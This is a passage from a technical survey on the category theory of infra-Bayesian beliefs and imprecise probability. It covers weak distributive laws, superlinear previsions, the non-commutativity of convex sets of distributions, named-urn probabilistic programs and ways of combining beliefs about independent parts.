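Convex sets restore a monad but not a distributive law, because the convex version of the planning rule violates the unit condition for D. A weak distributive law drops this condition and keeps naturality and the other three. According to Goubault-Larrecq, Gabriella Böhm first studied such weakenings in general, and Richard Garner noticed that this one applies to monads for programs. Goy and Petrişan then found the weak law from DP to PD. Here P is the monad of all subsets, not just finite ones, because the set of all distributions over a and b is infinite.

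We can derive the law from the relation "x is a member of A". The law sends a distribution Ξ over sets to the set of all distributions that x can have when we draw a pair (A, x) such that A follows Ξ and x is always in A. Goncharov and colleagues showed that this rule is the only candidate. Aristote (2025), in *Monotone weak distributive laws over the lifted powerset monad*, explains that extending a monad from functions to relations in this way produces weak laws systematically.

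The weak law picks out the part of PD that is a monad, though it doesn't make PD itself one. The procedure starts with any set A of distributions and assigns it probability 1. The law maps this point distribution to the set of all distributions over the elements of A, and the averages of these distributions form the convex hull of A. Applying the procedure again changes nothing, and the sets it leaves unchanged are exactly the convex ones. Under a full distributive law, the procedure would return A itself, so the sets can grow only because the weak law drops a condition.

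Flattening then swaps the middle two of the four moves, as it would for an ordinary distributive law. For convex sets, this gives the set of weighted averages in the formula for flat(𝒮). The composite monad includes all convex sets, even the empty one, while C includes only those that are nonempty and finitely generated.

Two layers of sets also have a weak distributive law but no full one. *Traces via Strategies in Two-Player Games* (2025) uses both weak laws to combine a player's choices with further sets or probabilities in the games it studies.

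### Superlinear previsions

Payoffs on infinite spaces have to respect the topology, so the construction on plain sets doesn't cover most infradistributions. Goubault-Larrecq extended it to all topological spaces. Sets of outcomes become nonempty compact sets, and distributions become valuations, which assign probabilities to open sets only. On a Polish space, valuations with total weight 1 are the same thing as probability distributions. The weak law sends a distribution Ξ over compact sets to

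{ ν : ν(U) ≥ Ξ(the chosen set lies inside U) for every open U }.

If Ξ selects {a, b} or {c, d} with equal chances, ν must give each pair a weight of at least ½, as before.

The resulting monad consists of superlinear previsions. A superlinear prevision F assigns a value between 0 and ∞ to every lower semicontinuous payoff f with values between 0 and ∞, and satisfies

- F(af) = aF(f) for a ≥ 0,
- F(f + f′) ≥ F(f) + F(f′),
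- if payoffs increase towards f, their values increase towards F(f).

F is normalised if F(1 + f) = 1 + F(f). Goubault-Larrecq had introduced these monads years earlier, on a narrower class of spaces.

The unit and flattening formulas match those for infradistributions, and in both cases the monad laws hold for the same reason as in the continuation monad.

| | Infradistributions | Superlinear previsions |
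|---|---|---|
| Certainty about x | η(x)(f) = f(x) | η(x)(f) = f(x) |
| Flattening | flat(Φ)(f) = Φ( h ↦ h(f) ) | flat(𝓕)(f) = 𝓕( F ↦ F(f) ) |
| Spaces | Polish | all topological spaces |
| Payoffs | bounded and continuous, of either sign | lower semicontinuous, from 0 to ∞ |

The proof that previsions are the composite monad uses two maps. One sends a compact set Q of distributions to its worst-case expectation, F(f) = min { ν(f) : ν in Q }. The other sends F back to the set { ν : ν(f) ≥ F(f) for every f }. Going from F to a set and back returns F. Going from Q to F and back returns the convex hull of Q, together with any valuations that are at least as large on every open set as some member of that hull. The two maps are the two directions of LF-duality without guaranteed payoffs. *Distributing Retractions, Weak Distributive Laws and Applications to Monads of Hyperspaces* (2025) starts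 from such a pair of maps instead of a weak distributive law, which makes the composite monad much easier to identify.

Goubault-Larrecq also treats a helper who maximises the payoff, which leads to sublinear previsions. A third version keeps track of both the best and the worst case. Both versions need restrictions on the spaces, such as local compactness for the version with a helper, but the version with an adversary works on every topological space.

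### Crisp infradistributions as previsions

On a Polish space, normalised superlinear previsions and crisp infradistributions are the same beliefs, since both correspond to nonempty compact convex sets of probability distributions. To get a crisp h from a prevision F, add a constant c large enough to make the payoff nonnegative, and subtract it afterwards:

h(f) = F(f + c) − c.

In the other direction, h extends to lower semicontinuous payoffs through increasing sequences of continuous ones, as it did for kernels with jumps.

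The condition on increasing payoffs serves the same purpose as the compactness condition on infradistributions. Suppose an agent knows nothing about a natural number, so that F(f) is the infimum of f. A payoff of 1 on the numbers up to n and 0 beyond has the value 0 for every n, but as n grows, these payoffs increase to the constant 1, which has the value 1. Complete ignorance about a natural number is therefore not a prevision, just as it is not an infradistribution.

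The choice of topology affects which kernels count as arrows. In Goubault-Larrecq's topology, a kernel K is continuous when x ↦ K(x)(f) is lower semicontinuous, so the Kleisli arrows of the normalised monad between Polish spaces are exactly the crisp kernels with jumps. No monad on Polish spaces could have these arrows, but a monad on all topological spaces can, because its spaces of beliefs needn't be Polish.

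Without normalisation, previsions and infradistributions differ more. Suppose X has a single point and the adversary can choose any scale from 1 to 2. The homogeneous infradistribution is h(c) = min(c, 2c), so a loss of 1 has value −2. On nonnegative payoffs h(c) = c, so the corresponding prevision is the same as the one for certainty. Because previsions ignore losses, they also avoid the Lipschitz obstruction. If the scales in a mixture grow too fast, a prevision can take the value ∞, while an infradistribution would have to give a loss the value −∞.

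### Guaranteed payoffs as extra outcomes

Crisp beliefs have no guaranteed payoffs, but we can represent some guaranteed payoffs by adding an extra outcome ⊤ to X. An a-measure (λμ, b) with λ + b = 1 is then a probability distribution over X ∪ {⊤}, with weight b on ⊤. Its value λμ(f) + b is the expectation of f, with f(⊤) set to 1.

A cohomogeneous infradistribution is a compact convex set of distributions over X ∪ {⊤}, because its minimal points all have λ + b = 1. Normalisation also requires at least one of the distributions to give ⊤ no weight. In the updated belief about Ellsberg's urn, for example, ⊤ stands for drawing a green ball, which did not happen and would have made both bets pay 1.

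Computer scientists use the same extra point to model programs that may terminate. *Combining Nondeterminism, Probability, and Termination* (Mio, Sarkis and Vignudelli, 2020) studies three monads that differ in how termination, written ⋆, interacts with choice and mixing.

| Monad | Extra axioms | Elements |
|---|---|---|
| C(· + 1) | none | nonempty convex sets of distributions over X and ⋆ |
| C↓ | a ∨ ⋆ = a | the sets in C(· + 1) that stay the same when we add every distribution with weight moved to ⋆ |
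| C + 1 | a ∨ ⋆ = a and a +ₚ ⋆ = ⋆ | convex sets of distributions over X, possibly empty |

The first monad comes from an ordinary distributive law. Adding a point can be combined with any monad this way, because the law only has to send each belief to itself and ⋆ to certainty about ⋆. Apart from the normalisation and the restriction to finitely generated sets, this monad describes cohomogeneous beliefs with payoffs of any size.

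If no payoff exceeds 1, an adversary never gains by choosing ⊤, so a ∨ ⋆ = a holds as well. The last axiom for convex semilattices then gives

a +ₚ b = a +ₚ (b ∨ ⋆) = (a +ₚ b) ∨ (a +ₚ ⋆),

which is why the sets in C↓ include distributions with weight moved to ⋆.

In C + 1, any chance of termination counts as termination, so a +ₚ ⋆ = ⋆ for every belief a. The empty set in Lynch's version of infradistributions behaves like ⋆, because its value is infinite and remains infinite when mixed with anything else. But this axiom is incompatible with a useful distance between beliefs. Mixing with a shared component should shrink distances, so the distance from a +ₚ a to a +ₚ ⋆ should be at most 1 − p times the distance from a to ⋆. Since a +ₚ a = a and a +ₚ ⋆ = ⋆, the distance from a to ⋆ is at most 1 − p times itself. It is therefore 0, and every belief equals ⋆. Mio and colleagues prove that the theory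 is trivial in this sense and use C↓ for distances instead.

### Is the infra-Bayesian monad P∘Δ∘(−+2)?

In an online discussion of monads as kinds of uncertainty, one participant identified the infra-Bayesian monad with P∘Δ∘(−+2). Here (−+2) adds to X a point ⊤ worth 1 and a point ⊥ worth 0, and P∘Δ stands for convex sets of distributions. On this view, infra-Bayesianism combines only probability, nondeterminism and reward.

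The belief h(f) = min(f₁, f₂ + 0.3) on a two-point space X is a counterexample. It is a C-additive infradistribution with two extreme a-measures: certainty about the first point with b = 0, and certainty about the second with b = 0.3. The second a-measure has λ + b = 1.3, which exceeds 1, so it cannot be represented as a probability distribution over X and two more points.

No other set of distributions over the four points gives the same h, even if payoffs are restricted to values between 0 and 1. A payoff of 1 at the first point and 0.7 at the second has value 1 under h, so every distribution in such a set would have to give it an expectation of at least 1. Since no outcome is worth more than 1, each distribution would have to put all its weight on the first point and ⊤. Lowering the payoff at the second point to 0 would then leave the value at 1, but under h the value falls to 0.3.

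The proposal does fit one of Appel's versions of the theory, in which payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and every generating a-measure has λ + b at most 1. The remaining weight, 1 − λ − b, goes on ⊥. Even in that version, different sets can describe the same belief. An adversary that can choose ⊥ can do no better with any other option, so {δ⊥} and the set of all distributions over ⊥ and x have the same worst-case expectations. The participant's axioms include a ∨ ⊤ = a and a ∨ ⊥ = ⊥, which identify such sets, whereas composing C with (−+2) leaves them distinct.

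Normalisation narrows the match further by requiring λ + b to be at least 1, which leaves no weight for ⊥. Among normalised infradistributions, the proposal covers exactly the cohomogeneous ones, for which one extra point is enough.

Another participant preferred one extra point for a different reason. They took the point to represent a contradiction between the agent's assumptions and its observations, which has no opposite for a second point to represent. In their reply, they favoured "homogeneous ultracontributions", the variant that *Infra-Bayesian Logic* uses. These are closed convex sets of subdistributions (measures with total weight at most 1), and they closely resemble the elements of C↓. If losses replace payoffs, the missing weight counts as a loss of 0, or equivalently a payoff of 1. The reply therefore also describes cohomogeneous beliefs, but without requiring h(0) = 0.

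Neither description covers the counterexample, because it adds a guaranteed payoff to a full probability distribution. We can represent such payoffs by attaching a bonus to each outcome. The example then becomes a choice between "first point, bonus 0" and "second point, bonus 0.3". In general, a set of distributions over pairs of an outcome and a nonnegative bonus assigns f the lowest expected value of f plus the bonus among its distributions. Every C-additive infradistribution has this form, since a minimal point (μ, b) is the distribution μ with a bonus of b on every outcome. Flattening adds the bonuses along each path, just as a pushforward adds guaranteed payoffs. Different bonuses with the same average give the same value, so this representation also describes some beliefs in more than one way. Infradistributions with scales above 1 need measures instead of probability distributions.

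### Programs with chance, choice and observations

Some current programming languages use convex sets of distributions and subdistributions to define what their programs mean. *noDice* (Gürtler and Kaminski, 2026) presents a language with coin flips, unspecified choices and observations. Its main example is a vehicle crossing a runway while a plane approaches. At each step the vehicle moves on with probability 0.5 or 0.75, and nothing is known about how it chooses between them. A sensor reports the true position 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. After the readings "left of the runway", "on the runway" and "right of the runway", the highest possible probability that the vehicle is still on the runway is about 3.6%.

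noDice compiles the program into a compact Markov decision process rather than trying every combination of unspecified choices, which can take exponentially many calculations. Replacing each choice with a fair coin flip would not bound this probability. noDice handles only loop-free programs with finitely many values, but it is faster than the best existing model checkers on some benchmarks.

Observations make it impossible to solve a program piece by piece in the obvious way. In another of Gürtler and Kaminski's examples, a fair coin lands heads and the program returns "true" with probability 0.75. If the coin lands tails, someone who wants the answer "true" picks one of two options:

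- Option A passes an observation with probability 0.5, and then returns "true" with probability 0.5.
- Option B passes an observation with probability 0.05, and then returns "true" with probability 0.05.

Taken alone, option A is better, since 0.5 is more than 0.05. But given that the program passes its observations, the overall probability of "true" is 0.667 with option A and 0.717 with option B. Option B nearly always fails its observation, so most of the remaining runs are ones where the coin landed heads.

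noDice finds the maximum with a bisection method, and off-event payoffs show how bisection can restore a step-by-step calculation. Guess that the answer is above 0.7, and give a failed observation a payoff of 0.7, "true" a payoff of 1 and "false" a payoff of 0. Option A is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.60, and option B is worth 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.7 ≈ 0.67. We can now choose option B without looking at the rest of the program. The whole program is worth 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.6675 ≈ 0.709, which is more than 0.7, so the guess was right. With a guess of 0.72, the program is worth about 0.718, so the answer is lower than that. The two numbers agree only when the off-event payoff equals the conditional probability itself, at about 0.717.

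## Order of choices and the failure of commutativity

In an ordinary probabilistic language, a programmer can swap two commands if neither uses the other's result. Tossing a coin and then rolling a die gives the same distribution over pairs as rolling first. In a language that also has unspecified choices, like noDice, such a swap can change the result. For example, the earlier bet that a fair coin matches an unknown bit was worth 0 with the coin first and 1/2 with the bit first.

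A monad is commutative if the order of two unrelated steps never matters. For beliefs, this means that every h₁ over X and h₂ over Y satisfy

h₁( x ↦ h₂( y ↦ f(x, y) ) ) = h₂( y ↦ h₁( x ↦ f(x, y) ) )

for every payoff f on pairs. If h₁ and h₂ are ordinary probability distributions, this is Fubini's theorem, which allows us to exchange two integrals. If both beliefs are sharp, each side is the minimum of f over the same set of pairs. The equation can fail when one belief is a probability distribution and the other is sharp, as with the coin and the bit.

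### What commutativity provides

Engineers and programmers often draw a system as boxes connected by wires. Each box is an uncertain step, and a wire carries the output of one box to the input of another. Two boxes side by side have no wire between them, and the drawing doesn't specify which runs first. It therefore has a definite meaning only if the order makes no difference. In symbols, writing f ⊗ g for f beside g, the steps have to satisfy the interchange law:

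(f₁ ⊗ g₁) then (f₂ ⊗ g₂) = (f₁ then f₂) ⊗ (g₁ then g₂).

A monad that supports such drawings needs a rule that combines a belief over X and a belief over Y into a belief over X×Y and is compatible with certainty and flattening. The monads with such a rule are exactly the commutative ones, as Shirazi (2024) recalls in *Commutativity and Kleisli Laws for Codensity Monads of Probability Measures*. If the monad is also affine, so that a step has no effect when its output is discarded, its Kleisli category is a Markov category. *Random Variables, Conditional Independence and Categories of Abstract Sample Spaces* (2025) lists several examples, including Markov kernels and programs that generate fresh names.

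Commutativity can fail even without Knightian uncertainty. Shirazi considers the monad that sends a set X to the probability measures that give a weight to every subset of X, and proves that the standard axioms of set theory don't settle whether it is commutative. It isn't commutative if there is a very large ordered set with a measure that gives every subset a weight of 0 or 1, and gives weight 0 to the points up to any given point. If we draw two points from this measure, the second is certain to be larger, because the points up to the first have weight 0. The joint distribution therefore depends on which point we draw first. For convex sets of distributions, commutativity already fails with a coin and a bit.

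### Why convex sets cannot commute

Suppose a fair coin picks a column of the following table and the adversary picks a row.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | s | t |
| Row 2 | u | v |

We write + for an equal mixture and ∨ for the adversary's choice. If the adversary moves first, the result is (s + t) ∨ (u + v). If the coin comes first, the result is (s ∨ u) + (t ∨ v). In a commutative monad these must be equal for all s, t, u and v. But both operations are also idempotent (a + a = a and a ∨ a = a) and symmetric, so

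a + b = (a + b) ∨ (b + a) = (a ∨ b) + (b ∨ a) = a ∨ b.

The first step uses the idempotence of ∨ and the symmetry of +, the second uses the interchange law, and the third uses the symmetry of ∨ and the idempotence of +. A coin toss between a and b would then be the same as the adversary's choice between them. A commutative monad therefore cannot contain both operations and keep them distinct, so the monad of crisp infradistributions is not commutative, and neither is the monad of any larger class of infradistributions.

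With convex sets, one side of the interchange still contains the other. Mixing distributes over choice in a convex semilattice, so

(s ∨ u) + (t ∨ v) = (s + t) ∨ (s + v) ∨ (u + t) ∨ (u + v).

The two extra options, s + v and u + t, come from plans in which the adversary's choice depends on the coin. Moving the adversary's choice after a chance step can therefore lower the value of a payoff but never raise it.

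Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, compare this argument with the Eckmann–Hilton argument, a classical proof that two operations that interchange and have units must coincide. They also point out that the constructions based on distributive laws don't avoid the problem. Two of these constructions each combine commutative monads into a non-commutative one.

| Construction | a ∨ a = a | a + a = a | Interchange |
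|---|---|---|---|
| Distributions over multisets | No | Yes | No |
| Indexed valuations | Yes | No | No |
| Convex sets of distributions | Yes | Yes | No |

Liell-Cock and Staton note that their conclusion about convex sets apparently contradicts a lemma Jacobs published in 2008.

### Two programs with unknown urns

Liell-Cock and Staton wanted a language for imprecise probability in which the usual rules for rewriting programs hold. They count infra-Bayesianism among the applications of imprecise probability, and thank Appel, Kosoy and Lynch for discussions. Their language has a fair coin and a "Knightian" draw, which takes a ball from a fresh urn of balls marked "true" or "false" in unknown proportions. They ask for two things:

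- Commands that don't use each other's results can be swapped, and a command whose result nobody uses can be deleted. These are commutativity and affineness.
- If both branches of an if-statement begin with the same command, that command can move in front of the if-statement. They call this hoisting.

Together, the two requirements make two different programs equal. Program 1 makes one Knightian draw, x, and program 2 makes two, x and y. Each program then tosses a fair coin and outputs a colour.

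| Coin | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | red if x is true, otherwise green | red if x is true, otherwise green |
| Tails | red if x is true, otherwise blue | red if y is true, otherwise blue |

Program 1 always gives red if x is true, and gives green or blue with probability 1/2 each if x is false. It therefore describes the line segment between these two distributions. Program 2 also allows x and y to differ, which adds two more distributions, one split equally between red and blue and the other between red and green. Its set is a parallelogram with these four distributions as corners, and program 1's segment is one of the diagonals.

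The difference affects how much an agent should pay for a bet. Suppose the bet pays 10 on green, loses 10 on blue and pays nothing on red. Under program 1, green and blue always have equal probabilities, so the expected payoff is exactly 0. Under program 2, it can be anything from −5 to 5, so the worst case is −5.

The following steps turn program 1 into program 2:

1. Swap the draw of x with the coin toss, so that the coin comes first (commutativity).
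2. Move the draw of x into both branches of the if-statement (hoisting).
3. In the tails branch, call the result y instead of x.
4. Add an unused draw to each branch, so that both branches draw x and y (affineness).
5. Move both draws in front of the if-statement (hoisting).
6. Swap them with the coin toss, so that the draws come first again (commutativity).

The derivation fails at step 1 for the convex-set monad. If the draw comes after the coin flip, the adversary can choose differently for heads and tails, so the segment becomes the parallelogram. The remaining steps do not change the parallelogram.

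In terms of the two operations, program 1 is red ∨ (green + blue) and program 2 is (red ∨ green) + (red ∨ blue). Equating them gives an instance of the reversed distributive law that makes all probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 indistinguishable. The law follows from idempotence and interchange, because a ∨ (b + c) = (a + a) ∨ (b + c) = (a ∨ b) + (a ∨ c).

### Naming the draws

After step 2, each branch contains its own draw, and the program doesn't specify whether the two branches use the same urn. Liell-Cock and Staton remove the ambiguity by naming every urn. Program 1 uses the urn a₁ in both branches. Step 3 can rename the result, but the urn is still a₁, so the derivation never reaches program 2, which uses a₁ for heads and a₂ for tails.

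A program with named urns is a table that gives an ordinary probability distribution for each possible set of answers:

| a₁ | a₂ | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | red | red |
| true | false | red | ½ red + ½ blue |
| false | true | ½ green + ½ blue | ½ red + ½ green |
| false | false | ½ green + ½ blue | ½ green + ½ blue |

The adversary picks a row, or mixes rows at random, before the program starts. Within a row, every step uses ordinary probability, so all the rewriting rules hold. We recover the convex set by taking all mixtures of the rows.

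The one-line argument now fails at its last step. Let a ∨ₙ b be the choice that gives a if the answer from urn n is "true" and b otherwise. Interchange still correctly gives a + b = (a ∨ₙ b) + (b ∨ₙ a), since either answer leaves one a and one b. The last step would replace b ∨ₙ a with a ∨ₙ b, which swaps the meanings of "true" and "false" for the urn. We can make that swap throughout a program, but not in only one branch.

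Using names also requires a rule for combining programs. If two people write programs and each calls an urn a₁, combining the programs would accidentally correlate the two urns. Liell-Cock and Staton therefore use a graded monad, which has a separate space of beliefs for each set of names. Composing a program that uses the set of names A with one that uses the set B gives a program that uses the union of A and B, after any renaming needed to make the two sets disjoint.

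### Tighter bounds, and when they are right

Every named program has a convex set, so we can compare two calculations. We can compose the named programs and then find the convex set, or find the convex set for each step and compose these as infrakernels. Liell-Cock and Staton prove that the first set always lies inside the second. Writing R for the map that sends a named program to its convex sets,

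R(g ∘ f) ⊆ R(g) ∘ R(f).

A functor would give equality, and a map with only this containment is called an op-lax functor. If f is the coin toss and g is the rest of program 1, the left side is the segment and the right side is the parallelogram. The proof compares g with a version of g that has a separate copy of the urns for each possible output of f. This version produces everything on the right side. If all the copies must give the same results, it produces only the left side.

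*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026), which turns the theory into a language embedded in Haskell, gives a longer example. A robot crosses a road in two moves, first to the middle and then to the far side. Each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 and has its own named urn. If a move fails, the robot stays where it is. The scores used here come from a later version of the example and are 10 for the far side, −10 for the middle and 0 for the near side. The last column treats the robot as an infra-MDP, in which the adversary sees whether the first move succeeded before it chooses the second probability.

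| | Named urns | Infrakernels |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the far side | 0.36 to 0.81 | 0.36 to 0.81 |
| Chance of ending in the middle | 0.18 to 0.48 | 0.15 to 0.60 |
| Worst expected score | −1.2 | −2.4 |

With named urns, the worst case is a probability of 0.6 for both moves. With infrakernels, the adversary chooses 0.6 for the first move. For the second, it chooses 0.6 if the robot has reached the middle of the road and 0.9 if the robot is still on the near side, because a successful move from there would take it into the middle.

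Which column is right depends on the robot. If its motor's reliability on each move is unknown but doesn't depend on the robot's position, the named urns are correct and the infrakernels are too pessimistic. If the road surface differs between the near side and the middle, the second probability can depend on the robot's position, and −1.2 is not guaranteed. A programmer can describe this case with a separate urn for each position, which gives the last column.

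Such a description can need many names. The week of dry and wet days needs 127 if the adversary chooses afresh at each point of the tree. The exact method in Liell-Cock and Staton tries every combination of answers, which would be 2^127 here, whereas working backwards with infrakernels takes 127 comparisons. They note that computing exact bounds is #P-hard in general, so no efficient method is likely to work for every program, and they offer two faster methods. One searches for the worst answers by gradient descent, but it can get stuck at an answer that isn't the worst. The other calculates with intervals and always gives valid bounds, but it doesn't keep track of which names are shared, so for program 1 and the payoff on green and blue it gives −5 to 5 instead of exactly 0.

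The language checks urn names before a program runs. Each program's type lists the urns it uses, and combining two programs that share an urn name produces an error. A programmer who wants to run the same subprogram twice has to tag the copies, as with the robot's two moves. Liell-Cock and Staton contrast this with noDice, where unspecified choices have no names.

A named draw also doesn't fully capture an unknown bias. Suppose a coin has one fixed chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent bets that two flips will match. A single named urn can set the chance to 0.4 or 0.6, and the bet is worth 0.52 in both cases, but it would be worth only 0.50 if the chance were 0.5. Mixing the two endpoints doesn't help, because the coin still has a chance of either 0.4 or 0.6 for both flips, so the bet is still worth 0.52. A hidden state that ranges over the whole interval, as in an infra-POMDP,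 gives the correct 0.50. Liell-Cock and Staton's theory allows choices with more than two options, but only finitely many, and they leave infinite outcome spaces and programs with an unlimited number of choices to future work.

### Could the names be dropped?

Named programs contain more information than the convex sets they describe. For example, "red if a is true, otherwise green" and "green if a is true, otherwise red" are different named programs, but both describe the set of all mixtures of red and green. Treating them as equal would be simpler.

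This causes trouble when we use the two programs inside a larger one. Suppose a fair coin decides whether to run one of them or to report the answer to a. A bet pays 1 for red or a report of "false", and 0 for green or a report of "true". With the first program, the bet has an expected payoff of 1/2 whichever answer the adversary picks. With the second, the adversary can pick "true" so that the bet pays nothing. So two programs that we had treated as equal would lead to different convex sets.

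Liell-Cock and Staton generalise this into a maximality theorem. Take any other model that

- uses the same system of names, including all the ways of relabelling them,
- interprets sequencing, parallel steps, copying and if-statements in a way that satisfies the two requirements,
- assigns each program without inputs the same convex set as before.

Such a model can't equate two programs that the named model distinguishes. The proof uses the same test, a larger program that runs the program in question with probability 1/2 and otherwise reports the answers to all the urns. Each combination of answers produces a different report, so each gives its own corner of the convex set. That corner determines what the program does for those answers, so if the sets are equal, the programs are equal.

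The theorem depends on the hoisting requirement. Furter, Huang and Zardini (2026), in *Composable Uncertainty in Symmetric Monoidal Categories for Design Problems*, give a Markov category for imprecise probability that has no names. They need diagrams of boxes and wires to have a definite meaning because they want to describe engineering systems made of uncertain components. An arrow from X to Y in their category is a nonempty set of Markov kernels, and two arrows compose by composing every kernel in the first set with every kernel in the second. So the adversary picks a whole kernel for each box in advance, and interchange holds because it holds for each choice of kernels.

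The part of program 1 after the coin toss is then a set of two kernels. One sends both heads and tails to red, and the other sends heads to green and tails to blue. For program 2, the set has four kernels. Both sets allow red or green after heads and red or blue after tails, so what each branch allows doesn't determine the arrow. An if-statement that joins two branches therefore has no unique meaning. Liell-Cock and Staton say this is why a similar construction isn't a counterexample to their theorem, though they think it could suit languages that don't need general if-statements.

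### The free product as a monoidal structure

Infra-Bayesian researchers had met the same obstacle a year earlier. Kosoy had told Lynch that there are "approximately 5 million ways" to compose infradistributions and infrakernels, each useful in some circumstances. Lynch's task was to find the categorical structure behind them. The free product was a promising candidate because it doesn't depend on order or grouping, and combining a belief with certainty about a single point leaves the belief unchanged. Lynch concluded that it gives the Kleisli category a copy-discard structure, which is like that of a Markov category except that a step can have an effect even when its output is discarded.

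According to a correction from the same day, the product must also be compatible with flattening. Without this, the interchange law fails and the category is only premonoidal. We can still run a step beside an idle wire, but running two steps side by side is defined only once we choose their order.

Two fair coins give a counterexample, though Lynch doesn't include one. Suppose one system tosses a coin on Monday and does nothing on Tuesday, while another does nothing on Monday and tosses a coin on Tuesday. We can combine the systems day by day or combine their whole histories.

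- Day by day, Monday's result is certain by the time of the second toss. The free product of a certain result and a fair coin is just a fair coin beside that result. The coins therefore match with probability 1/2.
- As whole histories, each system is a fair coin, and under their free product the probability of a match can be anything from 0 to 1.

The interchange law requires these to be the same. Neither coin involves any Knightian uncertainty, so the free product fails even where ordinary multiplication works.

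Another product wouldn't help if, when one belief is certain, it simply attaches the certain value to the other belief. To see this, we can replace the second coin with an unknown bit. If the coin's step comes on Monday and the bit's on Tuesday, combining day by day gives the direct product with the coin first, which values a match at 0. If the days are reversed, it gives the direct product with the bit first, which values a match at 1/2. The interchange law would require both to equal the product of the coin and the bit, so no product of this kind can satisfy it, including Appel's independent product.

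*Partial Markov Categories* (2025) relaxes a different condition. It studies copy-discard categories with conditionals, where a step can fail, as an observation does when it rules out some inputs. This would suit the empty set in Lynch's version of infradistributions. But copy-discard categories still obey the interchange law, and the coin and the bit never fail, so allowing failure doesn't remove the obstacle.

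### Can an agent combine unrelated beliefs?

The online discussion that identified the infra-Bayesian monad with P∘Δ∘(−+2) also argued that, because the monad is not commutative, an agent has no way to combine its beliefs about two unrelated coin tosses into one belief about the pair. On this view, an agent can have infra-Bayesian beliefs only about the world as a whole, and an algorithm could not learn about the parts of an environment separately and then combine the results.

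The direct, free and independent products all combine beliefs about two coins, but each keeps some properties of ordinary multiplication and gives up others. The disagreement is about what a combination should preserve.

| Way of combining | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Direct product | Agrees with running the steps in sequence, and with multiplication for ordinary probabilities | The order of the factors matters |
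| Free product | Symmetric and associative, and safe under any dependence | Allows correlation between unrelated coins, and doesn't exist for some beliefs that aren't crisp |
| Independent product | Symmetric, and agrees with multiplication for ordinary probabilities | Combining step by step can differ from combining whole histories |
| Named choices | Symmetric up to renaming, and satisfies interchange | Beliefs with the same expectations can be different, and reacting to earlier steps takes extra names |

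The earlier bet on a match between two coins, each with a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, is worth 0 under the free product, 0.4 under the direct and independent products, and 0.48 with a separate named urn for each coin. An agent that knew nothing else about the coins would have no reason to prefer one of these values, but it usually knows more, such as whether anything that influences the second coin could depend on the first. The products give different values because they make different assumptions about this dependence. This question does not arise in ordinary probability, where each coin has a single distribution and nothing is left to choose after the first toss.

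The practical objection is also weaker than it looks. For crisp beliefs, the direct, free and independent products agree on any payoff that is a sum of a payoff on each part. An agent with two unrelated businesses that cares about its total earnings can therefore value each business separately, without a joint belief. For other payoffs, the free product still gives the agent a safe lower bound.

The objection does hold for algorithms that simulate several parts at once and combine them at every step. With probabilities, such an algorithm gets the same answer whether it updates the parts in turn, updates them together or joins their histories at the end. With convex sets, these schedules can give the adversary different information. The designer of an infra-MDP with two components must therefore decide whether the uncertainty about one component can respond to what just happened in the other.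 If the program's update order determines this by default, the agent's policy could change.
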